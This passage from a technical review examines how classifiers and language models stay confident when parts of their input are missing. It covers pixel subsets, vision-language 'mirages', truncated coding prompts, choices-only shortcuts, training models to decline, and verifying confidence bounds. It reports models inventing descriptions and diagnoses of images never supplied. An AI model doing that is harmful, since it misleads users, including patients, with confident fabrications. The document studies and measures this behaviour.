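| Full images | The 5% chosen by backward selection | 92.5% |
| Full images | A random 5% | 10.0% |
| The chosen 5% | The chosen 5% | 92.5% |
| A random 5% | A random 5% | 50.3% |

The original network was also slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the complete images. Four people tried to classify images showing only the chosen pixels, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people classifying the intact images.

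Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a classifier is highly confident in a class because of parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful. The random pixels in the third row show that whether these networks keep their predictions depends on which pixels are removed. Their confidence rests on a few pixels that need not show the object.

The researchers argue that the patterns are real signals in the dataset, not just a quirk of overconfident networks. A new network trained only on the selected pixels was as accurate on the test images as one trained on full images, even when the pixels had been selected using a network of a different design. As with other shortcuts, the problem cannot be detected from test accuracy.

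The retraining experiment probably overstates how much signal there is. The network that chose the pixels had seen the whole image and kept those that best supported its own prediction, so the choice itself can reveal the prediction, much as removing the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid revealing the true labels of misclassified images. But the prediction is usually correct, so a new network could do well just by learning to recover it. Randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal the prediction in this way, so the 50.3% accuracy with them is firmer evidence that very sparse pixels carry a usable signal.

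For ImageNet, masking one pixel at a time would take more than a billion runs of the network per photograph. The researchers instead used gradients to mask many pixels at once, which can leave more pixels unmasked than necessary. Even so, Inception v3 reached 90% confidence with only 9% of the pixels on average, and many of those were near the borders. The remaining pixels for a "pizza" included the plate and the table, and those for a "traffic light" were sky.

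A network trained to resist small adversarial changes still overinterpreted CIFAR-10 images. Averaging the outputs of several networks, or dropping a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, enlarged the subsets of pixels needed for a confident prediction. For ResNet20, dropping pixels reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points and raised it on blurred or other corrupted images by 6 points.

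### Answers about images that are not there

Vision-language models are chat models that accept images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models about images without supplying any. They call a response a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt.

The first test had 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", which Gemini 3 Pro answered with a Texas plate, BYR 3342. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts commonly do, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but about as common once the prompt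 mentioned an attachment.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including brain scans and photographs of moles, 200 times each without supplying any images. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined.

The second test measured the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

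These percentages include lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing would keep 71% of its accuracy when the images are removed, even if it had learned nothing from the text. The paper gives enough detail to compare the figures with guessing for three of the benchmarks and three of the models. Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them.

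| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Every model did better than chance without the images and much better with them. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro do not support this on MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM, where the images more than doubled its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them.

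To see whether the models were guessing well, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, telling it to guess made it do worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if it had an image can use cues in the text that it does not use when told to guess. Benchmark developers often ask a model to guess to find questions that need no image, and that test would miss some of them. The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from one model and one prompt wording, which also asked for reasons.

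Some of the cues come from the benchmarks themselves. The researchers trained a small text-only model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the large models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. This shows that the questions reveal a lot about their answers, though the small model had been trained on that collection.

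Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each benchmark in the table, but chance alone would remove many questions. Three models guessing at random among five options would get 49% of the questions right between them. The cleaning also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images, below chance. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the models involved, as the researchers intend, but not for measuring how well a model sees.

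All four models in the accuracy test date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. In the first test, some newer versions produced more mirages than the ones they replaced, so making models more capable in general does not necessarily remove the problem.

A model might also ignore an image it is given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. Simple classifiers could often recognise these answers from the model's internal activity while it had the image. Given two wordings of the same question, only one of which led to a mirage-like answer, the classifiers identified which one it was in up to 97% of cases.

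Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text alone. In the second, it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. If so, removing cues from the text would prevent only the first kind. Their labels are indirect, because a model that examines the image and finds what the question led it to expect would give the same answer either way.

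### Programming problems with most of the text deleted

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used 50 problems from the programming-practice website LeetCode. They edited each problem's text in up to ten cumulative steps, asked language models for a Python program, and ran it on the original problem's tests. A program that passes solves the original problem, even if the edited text describes a different one.

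The deletion experiment tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the complete text, the models solved roughly 85% to 92% of the problems. At the heaviest deletion, about 85% of their programs still passed, so deletion made little difference.

It is unclear how much text was gone by then. The abstract gives the figure as 90% of the prompt, but the method as described deletes 10% of the remaining tokens at each step, which would remove only about 65% of the text after ten steps (1 − 0.9^10). The results section also reports a collapse once at least 80% of the words were gone (in the version with the function name hidden), which is more than the described method would ever delete.

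The 85% is weak evidence of under-sensitivity, because the deletions spared the code that came with each problem, including the name of the function to write. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with the neutral word "solved", the median pass rate at the heaviest deletion fell to 65%. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. A programmer who has memorised the collection may be able to identify a problem from a descriptive function name, and giving the usual solution is then correct. The instructions also required code, so the models could not ask for the missing details.

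Another experiment changed the meaning of the problem, for example by replacing "max" with "min". It included the same three models and three versions built for longer reasoning: o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the function name intact, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, compared with 34% when the name was hidden. Part of the difference may arise because a name that describes the original task contradicts the edited text. The reasoning versions, tested only with hidden names, were no better at detecting the change.

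These figures could be too high or too low. The paper counts the 54% of programs that failed the original tests as reactions to the change, but some may be wrong for both versions of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words, and nobody wrote tests for the altered problems, so some edits may have left the original solution correct. The experiment still gives better evidence than the deletions, because a model that reads "min" in place of "max" has the information it needs to change its answer.

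### Whether success on partial input is a flaw

Language models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the choices alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat this as a defect of the format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct choice without seeing the question, and tested it on questions held out from training.

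| Benchmark | Guessing | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

To make MMLU harder, MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by a language model, which apparently made the right answers easier to spot. On MMMU-Pro, the small model scored 51% without the question or the image. This suggests that some of the success in the missing-image test came from the answer choices, although the two studies describe different numbers of choices for that benchmark.

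Chandak and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than producing an answer. They recommend having the model write its own answer and having another model compare it with a reference answer.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that such success is not always a flaw. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, only the answer choices from three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. All did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

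They then read 180 written explanations in which three of the models reasoned about ARC choices. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, rejected choices that were false whatever the question, or guessed the question. These guesses matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the correct answer and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. For MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

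A model that reconstructs the question and then answers it is using knowledge that the test was meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the evidence. A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, although these explanations passed several standard checks. The models might also have seen the questions in training and remembered them. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, which makes simple recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

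The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A classifier trained on a benchmark's answer choices will exploit any regularity that separates right answers from wrong ones, so its success shows that the benchmark has such regularities. As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that other models use them, especially when those models also see the question. The explanations show that a model without this training can succeed for better reasons, but that doesn't make the regularities harmless.

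*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit designed to separate the two cases question by question. Three models answer from the choices alone and then guess the question. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guessed question doesn't match the original. GPT-5 compares the questions, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 82% of a validation sample. An audit of 12 benchmarks flagged 21% of the questions in one of them. The rule can still miss shortcuts, because a model might guess the question correctly but choose its answer using a shallow cue.

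A prediction should survive only if the remaining content still determines the answer. A model can sometimes infer a science question from its four answer choices, but it cannot infer what a particular patient's X-ray shows from the words "Is there a fracture?" The best available response is to estimate how common fractures are and state that the X-ray is missing. A model that describes a fracture on an X-ray it never received has made an error, even if the patient has a fracture. This criticism does not apply to the models in the choices-only study, which could identify what was missing and were instructed to answer anyway.

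### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The lowest loss that any model can reach using both the question and the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q). The difference is

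H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image. It measures how much the image adds to what the question already reveals.

Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. A model that ignores the image loses 1 bit per question if the wording leaves both answers equally likely, 0.47 bits if it makes one answer 90% likely, and 0.08 bits if it makes one answer 99% likely. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question alone nearly determines the answer. How often this happens varies greatly. Across ten kinds of material, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, Ahmed and colleagues found that images raised the accuracy of commercial models by 1 to 77 percentage points.

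Ordinary training also pairs every question with its own image. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on how a model responds to a blank or unrelated image, and nothing teaches the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then responds as if it had the image that usually accompanies such a question.

Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that passes image information to the language model, by having it match each question to the right image among five. The second trains small add-on weights in the language model. Each question appears four times, and the model must answer when the question comes with its own image and decline when it comes with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind.

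The theory supports the first stage only loosely. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding a certain contrast between right and wrong images to the training loss rules out models that ignore the image, but they use a different contrast in their method. When they trained with the one from the proof, mirages remained about as common as before.

They tested ten open models, some trained with more than one random seed, for a total of 15 trained versions. The test had 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. A language model judged the responses using a description of the image actually shown. The models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and on 2.9% to 18.1% after. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to call too many responses mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

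The table breaks the results down for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined to answer about the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to recognise blank images almost perfectly but still often answered a question about one chest X-ray when given a different one. This error is harder to notice in practice, because a mix-up of patients' files produces this kind of input.

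The last row shows how often the model declined valid questions, which Ahmed and colleagues call false abstention. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four seeds and was highest on the seeds with the fewest mirages. On one seed of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. After training, developers can reduce false abstention, at the risk of more mirages, by making the first word of a refusal less likely. On one Qwen seed, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with mirages at 10.3%.

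Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only the second stage and varied the examples.

| Training examples | Mirages | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Right images, with some unanswerable text questions to decline | 77.3% | 0.4% |

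Ordinary training on questions with their own images more than doubled the mirage rate (second row), which supports the account of where mirages come from. The last row shows that the model has to see examples in which the image makes the question unanswerable, because practice in refusing is not enough. Randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and add a filter that rejects images unrelated to the question. The best filters matched TIDE's mirage rate on this model at a similar or somewhat higher rate of false abstention. TIDE answered more valid questions correctly (45.4%, against 38.4% and 40.2% for two such filters) because a filter cannot improve the model's answers. When prompted to abstain if unsure, the original model had a mirage rate of 7.0% but declined 38.0% of valid questions.

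The training carried over to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. It did not improve results on HallusionBench, which tests whether models read images correctly. When the researchers gradually blurred the right images, a model trained with both stages declined to answer more and more often, from 29.2% of the time at first to 63.0% at the heaviest blur.

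## Requiring that confidence not rise when words are deleted

Training a model to decline makes unjustified predictions less common, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. To get a guarantee for individual text inputs, Welbl and colleagues required that a model's confidence not rise no matter which words are deleted, and built a verifier that can check one input in about a hundredth of a second.

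Let x be a text, ŷ the class that the classifier predicts for it, and P(ŷ | x) the probability it gives to that class. The non-increase requirement is

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ that deleting words from x can produce.

Welbl and colleagues call this requirement conservative because it forbids only a rise in confidence. A rule about how far confidence should fall would be contentious, because deleting a word like "the" should change almost nothing, while deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. The requirement allows confidence to stay the same or fall after a deletion, and it allows the prediction to change.

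Ordinary training does not meet even this requirement. SNLI is a standard collection of inference pairs whose premises are photo captions. For 20% of its test pairs, Welbl and colleagues could delete at least 78% of the premise words without lowering the model's confidence. They found these deletions by beam search, which removes one word at a time and keeps several of the most promising versions at each step. Beam search can miss deletions, so the problem may be worse than this.

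### The classifier

The verifier works on the decomposable attention model, a classifier from 2016. It was about five percentage points less accurate on SNLI than the best models of 2020. It starts with one vector for each word and then takes four steps:

1. For every pair of a premise word p and a hypothesis word h, it computes a match score F(p)·F(h). F is a small network, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.
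2. For each word, a softmax turns its match scores into attention weights that add up to one. The classifier uses these weights to average the word vectors of the other sentence, so each word gets a summary of the words that match it.
3. A second network, G, turns each word and its summary into a new vector.
4. The classifier adds up the new vectors within each sentence, and a third network, H, turns the two totals into scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

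Word order plays no part in any of these steps, which makes the effect of a deletion easy to trace.

### From one deletion to all of them

Suppose that one premise word at a known position disappears. The match scores between the remaining words stay the same. Each remaining premise word also keeps its summary, because the summary comes from the intact hypothesis. The premise total therefore just loses one term. The summaries of the hypothesis words do change, since the weight of the missing word passes to the others:

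new weight = old weight / (1 − weight of the deleted word).

In an invented example, the hypothesis word "toy" gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the premise words "toy", "holding" and "boy", whose vectors have first entries of 2, 1 and −1. The table shows the first entry of the summary after each deletion.

| Deleted premise word | Remaining weights | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.50 |
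| "toy" | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "holding" | 0.875, 0.125 | 1.63 |
| "boy" | 0.78, 0.22 | 1.78 |

These values are exact apart from rounding. If the position of the deleted word is unknown, the verifier computes the result for every position and takes the lowest and highest values of each entry, which are 0.33 and 1.78 here.

Deleting several words at once would produce too many cases to list, so the verifier uses two shortcuts. A weighted average always stays within the range of the numbers it averages, so the summary in the example stays between −1 and 2 whichever words are deleted, as long as at least one is left.

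The other shortcut concerns the premise total. The last operation in G is the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so each deletion makes every entry of the total smaller. The total is therefore highest when only the word with the smallest contribution is missing, and lowest when only that word is left. If g_r is the contribution of word r to one entry and v is the original total, then after any deletion

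smallest g_r ≤ new total ≤ v − smallest g_r.

With contributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the total starts at 1.6 and ends up between 0.2 and 1.4.

Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the rest of the network to the class scores. The verifier then computes the probability of the predicted class with that class's score at its upper limit and the other scores at their lower limits. If this probability is no higher than the original confidence, no deletion that leaves at least one word can violate the requirement.

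The limits are loose because they combine deletions that cannot occur together. In the example, the verifier allows the summary to reach 2 while the total reaches 1.4. The summary reaches 2 only if "toy" is the only premise word left. If the contributions belong to the same three words in the same order, the total reaches 1.4 only if "boy" is the only word missing.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem for this requirement than for invariance. An invariance proof can succeed despite some error in the bounds, because the predicted class starts with a margin over the others. The non-increase requirement compares confidence on each shortened text with confidence on the original, so it starts with no such margin. If deleting "a" lowers confidence by 0.001, the requirement holds for that deletion, but an error of 0.002 in the bounds is enough to prevent a proof.

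### Six ways to train the classifier

Welbl and colleagues trained the classifier in six ways on SNLI and on MNLI, a more varied collection with longer premises. They deleted words only from the premise, although they saw the same problem with hypotheses.

Standard training was the baseline. Data augmentation added texts with randomly chosen words missing and penalised any rise in confidence on them. Two versions of adversarial training searched for the largest rise, one among 512 random deletions and the other by beam search. Entropy regularisation, which Feng and colleagues had found helpful, rewarded less confident predictions. Bound training penalised the network whenever the verifier's upper limit on the correct class's probability exceeded that class's probability on the original text. As in other certified training, it began with an easy version of the task, then gradually widened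 the ranges and raised the number of deleted words from 1 to 48.

In the table, "verified" means verified accuracy. "No violation found" is the share of examples that were labelled correctly and for which a beam search, keeping ten versions at each step, found no rise in confidence. As with invariance, the true share lies between the two. All figures are percentages.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | SNLI no violation found | MNLI accuracy | MNLI verified | MNLI no violation found |
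|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 60.00 | 7.77 | 8.77 |
| Data augmentation | 76.37 | 5.09 | 6.27 | 62.02 | 1.93 | 4.26 |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89 | 1.79 | 4.16 | 61.89 | 2.60 | 5.04 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 58.74 | 0.45 | 7.44 |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 60.74 | 8.83 | 9.47 |
| Bound training | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 44.95 | 17.44 | 19.07 |

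Beam search found a violation for about 96% of the SNLI pairs that the classifier with standard training labelled correctly. Bound training raised verified accuracy more than sixfold on SNLI and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. On MNLI, it more than doubled verified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 points.

Even the first row reflects some loss of accuracy. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained the same type of classifier in the usual way and reached 84.7% on SNLI and 72.0% on MNLI. Most of the difference is probably because Welbl and colleagues chose the settings of all their networks, and when to stop training, to maximize verified accuracy.

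The next table gives the time each check took for 300 SNLI pairs on one graphics processor.

| Check | Time | Most network runs per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 2 s | 1 |
| Interval bounds | 3 s | 2 |
| Beam search | 505 s | 10 for each word |
| Exhaustive search, with a cap | 45,674 s | 200,000 |

The exhaustive search took nearly 13 hours even though it stopped at the first violation. The cap is too low to cover all 262,144 subsets of words that could be deleted from an 18-word text.

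### Violations and missing proofs

To separate real violations from missing proofs, Welbl and colleagues used SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens, which are short enough for a computer to try every deletion. All three columns count only pairs the classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | Truly meets the requirement | Verified | No violation found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, beam search | 31.90% | 5.13% | 32.14% |
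| Bound training | 20.68% | 19.29% | 20.94% |
| Entropy regularisation | 8.90% | 8.35% | 9.28% |
| Data augmentation | 8.59% | 6.48% | 8.78% |
| Adversarial, random | 6.88% | 1.87% | 7.03% |
| Standard | 5.13% | 4.34% | 5.37% |

For the classifier with standard training, the verifier certified about 85% of the correctly labelled pairs that met the requirement (4.34% out of 5.13%). The 4.34% rate is therefore low mainly because of the classifier's behaviour, not because the bounds are loose. Beam search was also reliable on these short inputs, missing violations on fewer than 0.4% of pairs.

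Adversarial training with beam search is the exception. The resulting network labelled the input correctly and met the requirement on 31.90% of short inputs, far more than the bound-trained network, but the verifier could prove this for only 5.13%. Verified accuracy therefore ranks these two networks in the wrong order, because bound training narrows a network's ranges as well as improving its behaviour, and adversarial training does nothing to keep the ranges narrow.

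Adversarial training does not always perform best, however. On MNLI, the adversarially trained network labelled only 7.44% of pairs correctly without beam search finding a violation. The bound-trained network was less accurate overall but had a verified accuracy of 17.44%. MNLI premises are 6.2 tokens longer on average, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that methods relying on random deletions did worse there because there are more possible deletions. A search during training can also cover only a smaller share of those deletions.

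### A classifier that never reads the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI pairs and 53.9% of MNLI pairs correctly, although the label is supposed to describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording. They often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, to contradict a premise. They chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" for entailed hypotheses.

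Deleting premise words cannot affect a classifier that never reads them, so it meets Welbl and colleagues' version of the requirement on every pair, and its verified accuracy equals its accuracy. Verified accuracy also equals accuracy for a classifier that gives every pair the same answer. The two studies use slightly different MNLI test sets, but the gaps are large.

| Classifier | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | MNLI accuracy | MNLI verified |
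|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 34.3% | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only | 67.0% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Decomposable attention, bound training | 75.5% | 18.4% | 45.0% | 17.4% |

The bound-trained classifier has lower verified accuracy than a classifier that has learned nothing. This makes verified accuracy a poor training target, because a classifier can easily raise it by ignoring the premise. On MNLI, the bound-trained network was even less accurate than the hypothesis-only classifier, so it may have partly stopped using the premise.

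Testing a network on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong could show whether the network ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues call these pairs hard. The decomposable attention model in their study scored 69.4% on the hard SNLI pairs and 92.4% on the rest. A network that ignored the premise would do much worse on the hard pairs. If the requirement also applied to hypothesis words, the hypothesis-only classifier would no longer meet it automatically, but the constant classifier still would.

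### Evidence against the predicted class

The requirement looks undemanding, but it conflicts with something a good classifier should do, which is to weigh evidence on both sides. A small change to the toy classifier shows the conflict. Let the score be

2a + b − c − 1.5,

so that c now counts against the positive class. At (1,1,1) the score is 0.5. With two classes, the softmax formula gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.62. Deleting c, by setting it to 0, raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The classifier has violated the requirement, although it did nothing wrong. It was less sure while there was a reason for doubt, and it became surer when the reason disappeared.

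A classifier that adds up separate contributions in this way meets the requirement at an input exactly when none of the features present counts against the prediction, because deleting one that did would raise the classifier's confidence. If each word of a text independently had a 20% chance of counting against the prediction, a ten-word text would meet the requirement 11% of the time and a twenty-word text 1% of the time.

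The requirement causes a problem for film reviews that mix praise and criticism. A classifier can reasonably label "great acting, dull plot" as positive, but the requirement then forbids it from being more confident about "great acting" alone. To treat a mixed review as less clearly positive than its favourable half, the classifier would have to label the mixed review negative.

Welbl and colleagues note that deleting a word that weakens a statement, such as "somewhat", can rightly make a classifier more confident, though they say such words are very rare in their data. But hedging words are only a small part of the evidence that can count against a prediction, which also includes words like "dull" when the prediction is positive.

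Perfect probabilities would not help. Suppose that the rest of a text makes the predicted class 80% likely, and that one more word either raises this to 90% or lowers it to 70%, equally often. If the word is missing, the right probability is the average, 80%. A classifier that gives exactly these probabilities violates the requirement on every text in which the word lowered the figure to 70%, which is half of them. The same happens with any informative word that can lower the probability of a class without changing the prediction. (The calculation assumes that the classifier treats the word as unknown. Since deletion leaves no gap, it might instead read the shorter text as complete, as in the review example.)

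How well this requirement suits inference depends on the label. It suits entailment and contradiction because, if the words of a premise state separate facts, deleting some of them cannot make the premise entail or contradict a hypothesis more surely. Exceptions involve words such as "not", "without" and "few".

Neutral pairs are different because deleting words from the premise can justify more confidence in the label. Gururangan and colleagues report that the data were collected by defining a neutral hypothesis as one that might be true given the premise. A premise with fewer facts usually leaves more open, which makes "might be true" a better description. Suppose a premise mentions a man at a bus stop with a suitcase, and the hypothesis is that he is going on holiday. The suitcase is weak evidence for the hypothesis, so deleting it should make a classifier more confident in "neutral",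 but the requirement forbids this. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral. The published results do not separate the three labels, so they don't show how many violations are of this harmless kind.

Irrelevant words can also cause violations. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered language models' confidence on all but one of the measures it used. Deleting that evidence would presumably raise their confidence again. This behavior is a flaw, but it is over-sensitivity to words that should not matter, and the requirement was meant to detect under-sensitivity.

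Counter-evidence cannot explain the most extreme cases. Deleting 78% of a premise usually removes most of the support for the prediction, so a classifier that is still as confident as before is under-sensitive. But such a case counts the same in the published rates as a confidence increase of 0.001 after one word is deleted.

### One rise is enough

The requirement is also hard to meet because there are so many possible deletions. A ten-word premise has 1,022 shortened versions with at least one word left, and a rise in confidence on any of them is a violation. If each version independently had a 99% chance of causing no rise, the premise would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of passing. In practice the versions are far from independent because most of them share words, which is why pass rates are a few per cent instead of practically zero.

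If a classifier only added up each word's contribution, it would be enough to check each deletion on its own. In a classifier with attention, a deleted word's weight passes to the remaining words, so the effect of one deletion depends on which other words are already gone.

With standard training, the MNLI network met the requirement more often than the SNLI network despite MNLI's longer premises, so length is not the whole explanation. The MNLI network was also much less accurate, and a network that extracts less information from the premise may gain less confidence when parts of it are deleted.

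### Other requirements for deletion

A tolerance would excuse small rises. The requirement becomes

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) + τ,

where τ might be 0.05. A tolerance would also give the verifier the room for error that it lacks. It would not excuse every legitimate rise, since the altered toy classifier needs a τ of almost 0.2, and it has an unwelcome side effect. With τ at 0.05, every prediction made with at least 95% confidence passes automatically, because no probability exceeds one. The most overconfident classifier would do best.

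Measuring the rise in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this. In the example of the boy with the toy, confidence rose from 86.4% to 91.9%, a rise of 0.58 in log-odds. Starting from 99%, the same rise in log-odds would bring confidence to only 99.4%, but it would count equally.

Welbl and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which each further deletion must leave confidence no higher than it was just before, and in the strictest version must lower it. This rules out some correct behaviour that the original requirement allows. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is not bad" as positive. Deleting "not" should make the positive class very unlikely. Deleting "bad" as well leaves "The film is", which has no clear sentiment, so the probability of the positive class should go back up. It stays below its original value, so only the stricter rule is violated. The strictest version would also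 require confidence to fall when even a word like "the" is deleted.

A looser version of the requirement applies on average. Statisticians often replace missing data with several plausible values and measure uncertainty by how much the results vary. By analogy, van Buuren (2026) proposes in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* that a language model's uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. He tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on questions about short passages. He cut each passage off after a certain share of its characters and asked every question ten times. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one, and entropy measured how widely the answers were spread.

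In 148 cases where the answer depended on the passage, removing the whole passage reduced accuracy to 5% but confidence only to 52%. Entropy rose steadily as the passage got shorter. Van Buuren acknowledges that this rise is partly due to how he selected the cases, since he chose ones with high entropy without the passage and low entropy with it. The same pattern appeared more weakly in the full sample of 400.

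These results show that a rule against rising confidence can be weak. Average confidence fell, so the model would satisfy the rule on average even though it was right one time in twenty and confident half the time.

In one of van Buuren's examples, the model was asked what "AFC" stands for. It answered "American Football Conference" with the passage and, in the responses shown, "Asian Football Confederation" or a close variant without it. This confident switch to a wrong answer satisfies the non-increase requirement, because the requirement tracks only the probability of the original answer, which fell to zero. Entropy also misses the error, because the model was just as consistent as before. About 10% of the 400 questions were of this type.

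In another example, the model named the Denver Broncos as the AFC team at Super Bowl 50 with or without the passage. A rule that required more uncertainty whenever text was removed would penalise it for knowing the answer.

The most precise alternative is to delete only content that the answer needs. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) did this for models that check a claim against evidence. A program removed whole sentences, or optional parts of a sentence such as dates, numbers and adverbs, so that the rest stayed grammatical. Human annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. If it was not, the correct label became "not enough information", or "not supported" in a dataset without that label.

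They tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on evidence for which all three had originally been right. They chose 1,000 cases for each row of the table, so the figures are not overall error rates.

| Models' verdict on the shortened evidence | Cases in which people found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three: sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| Models disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three: insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

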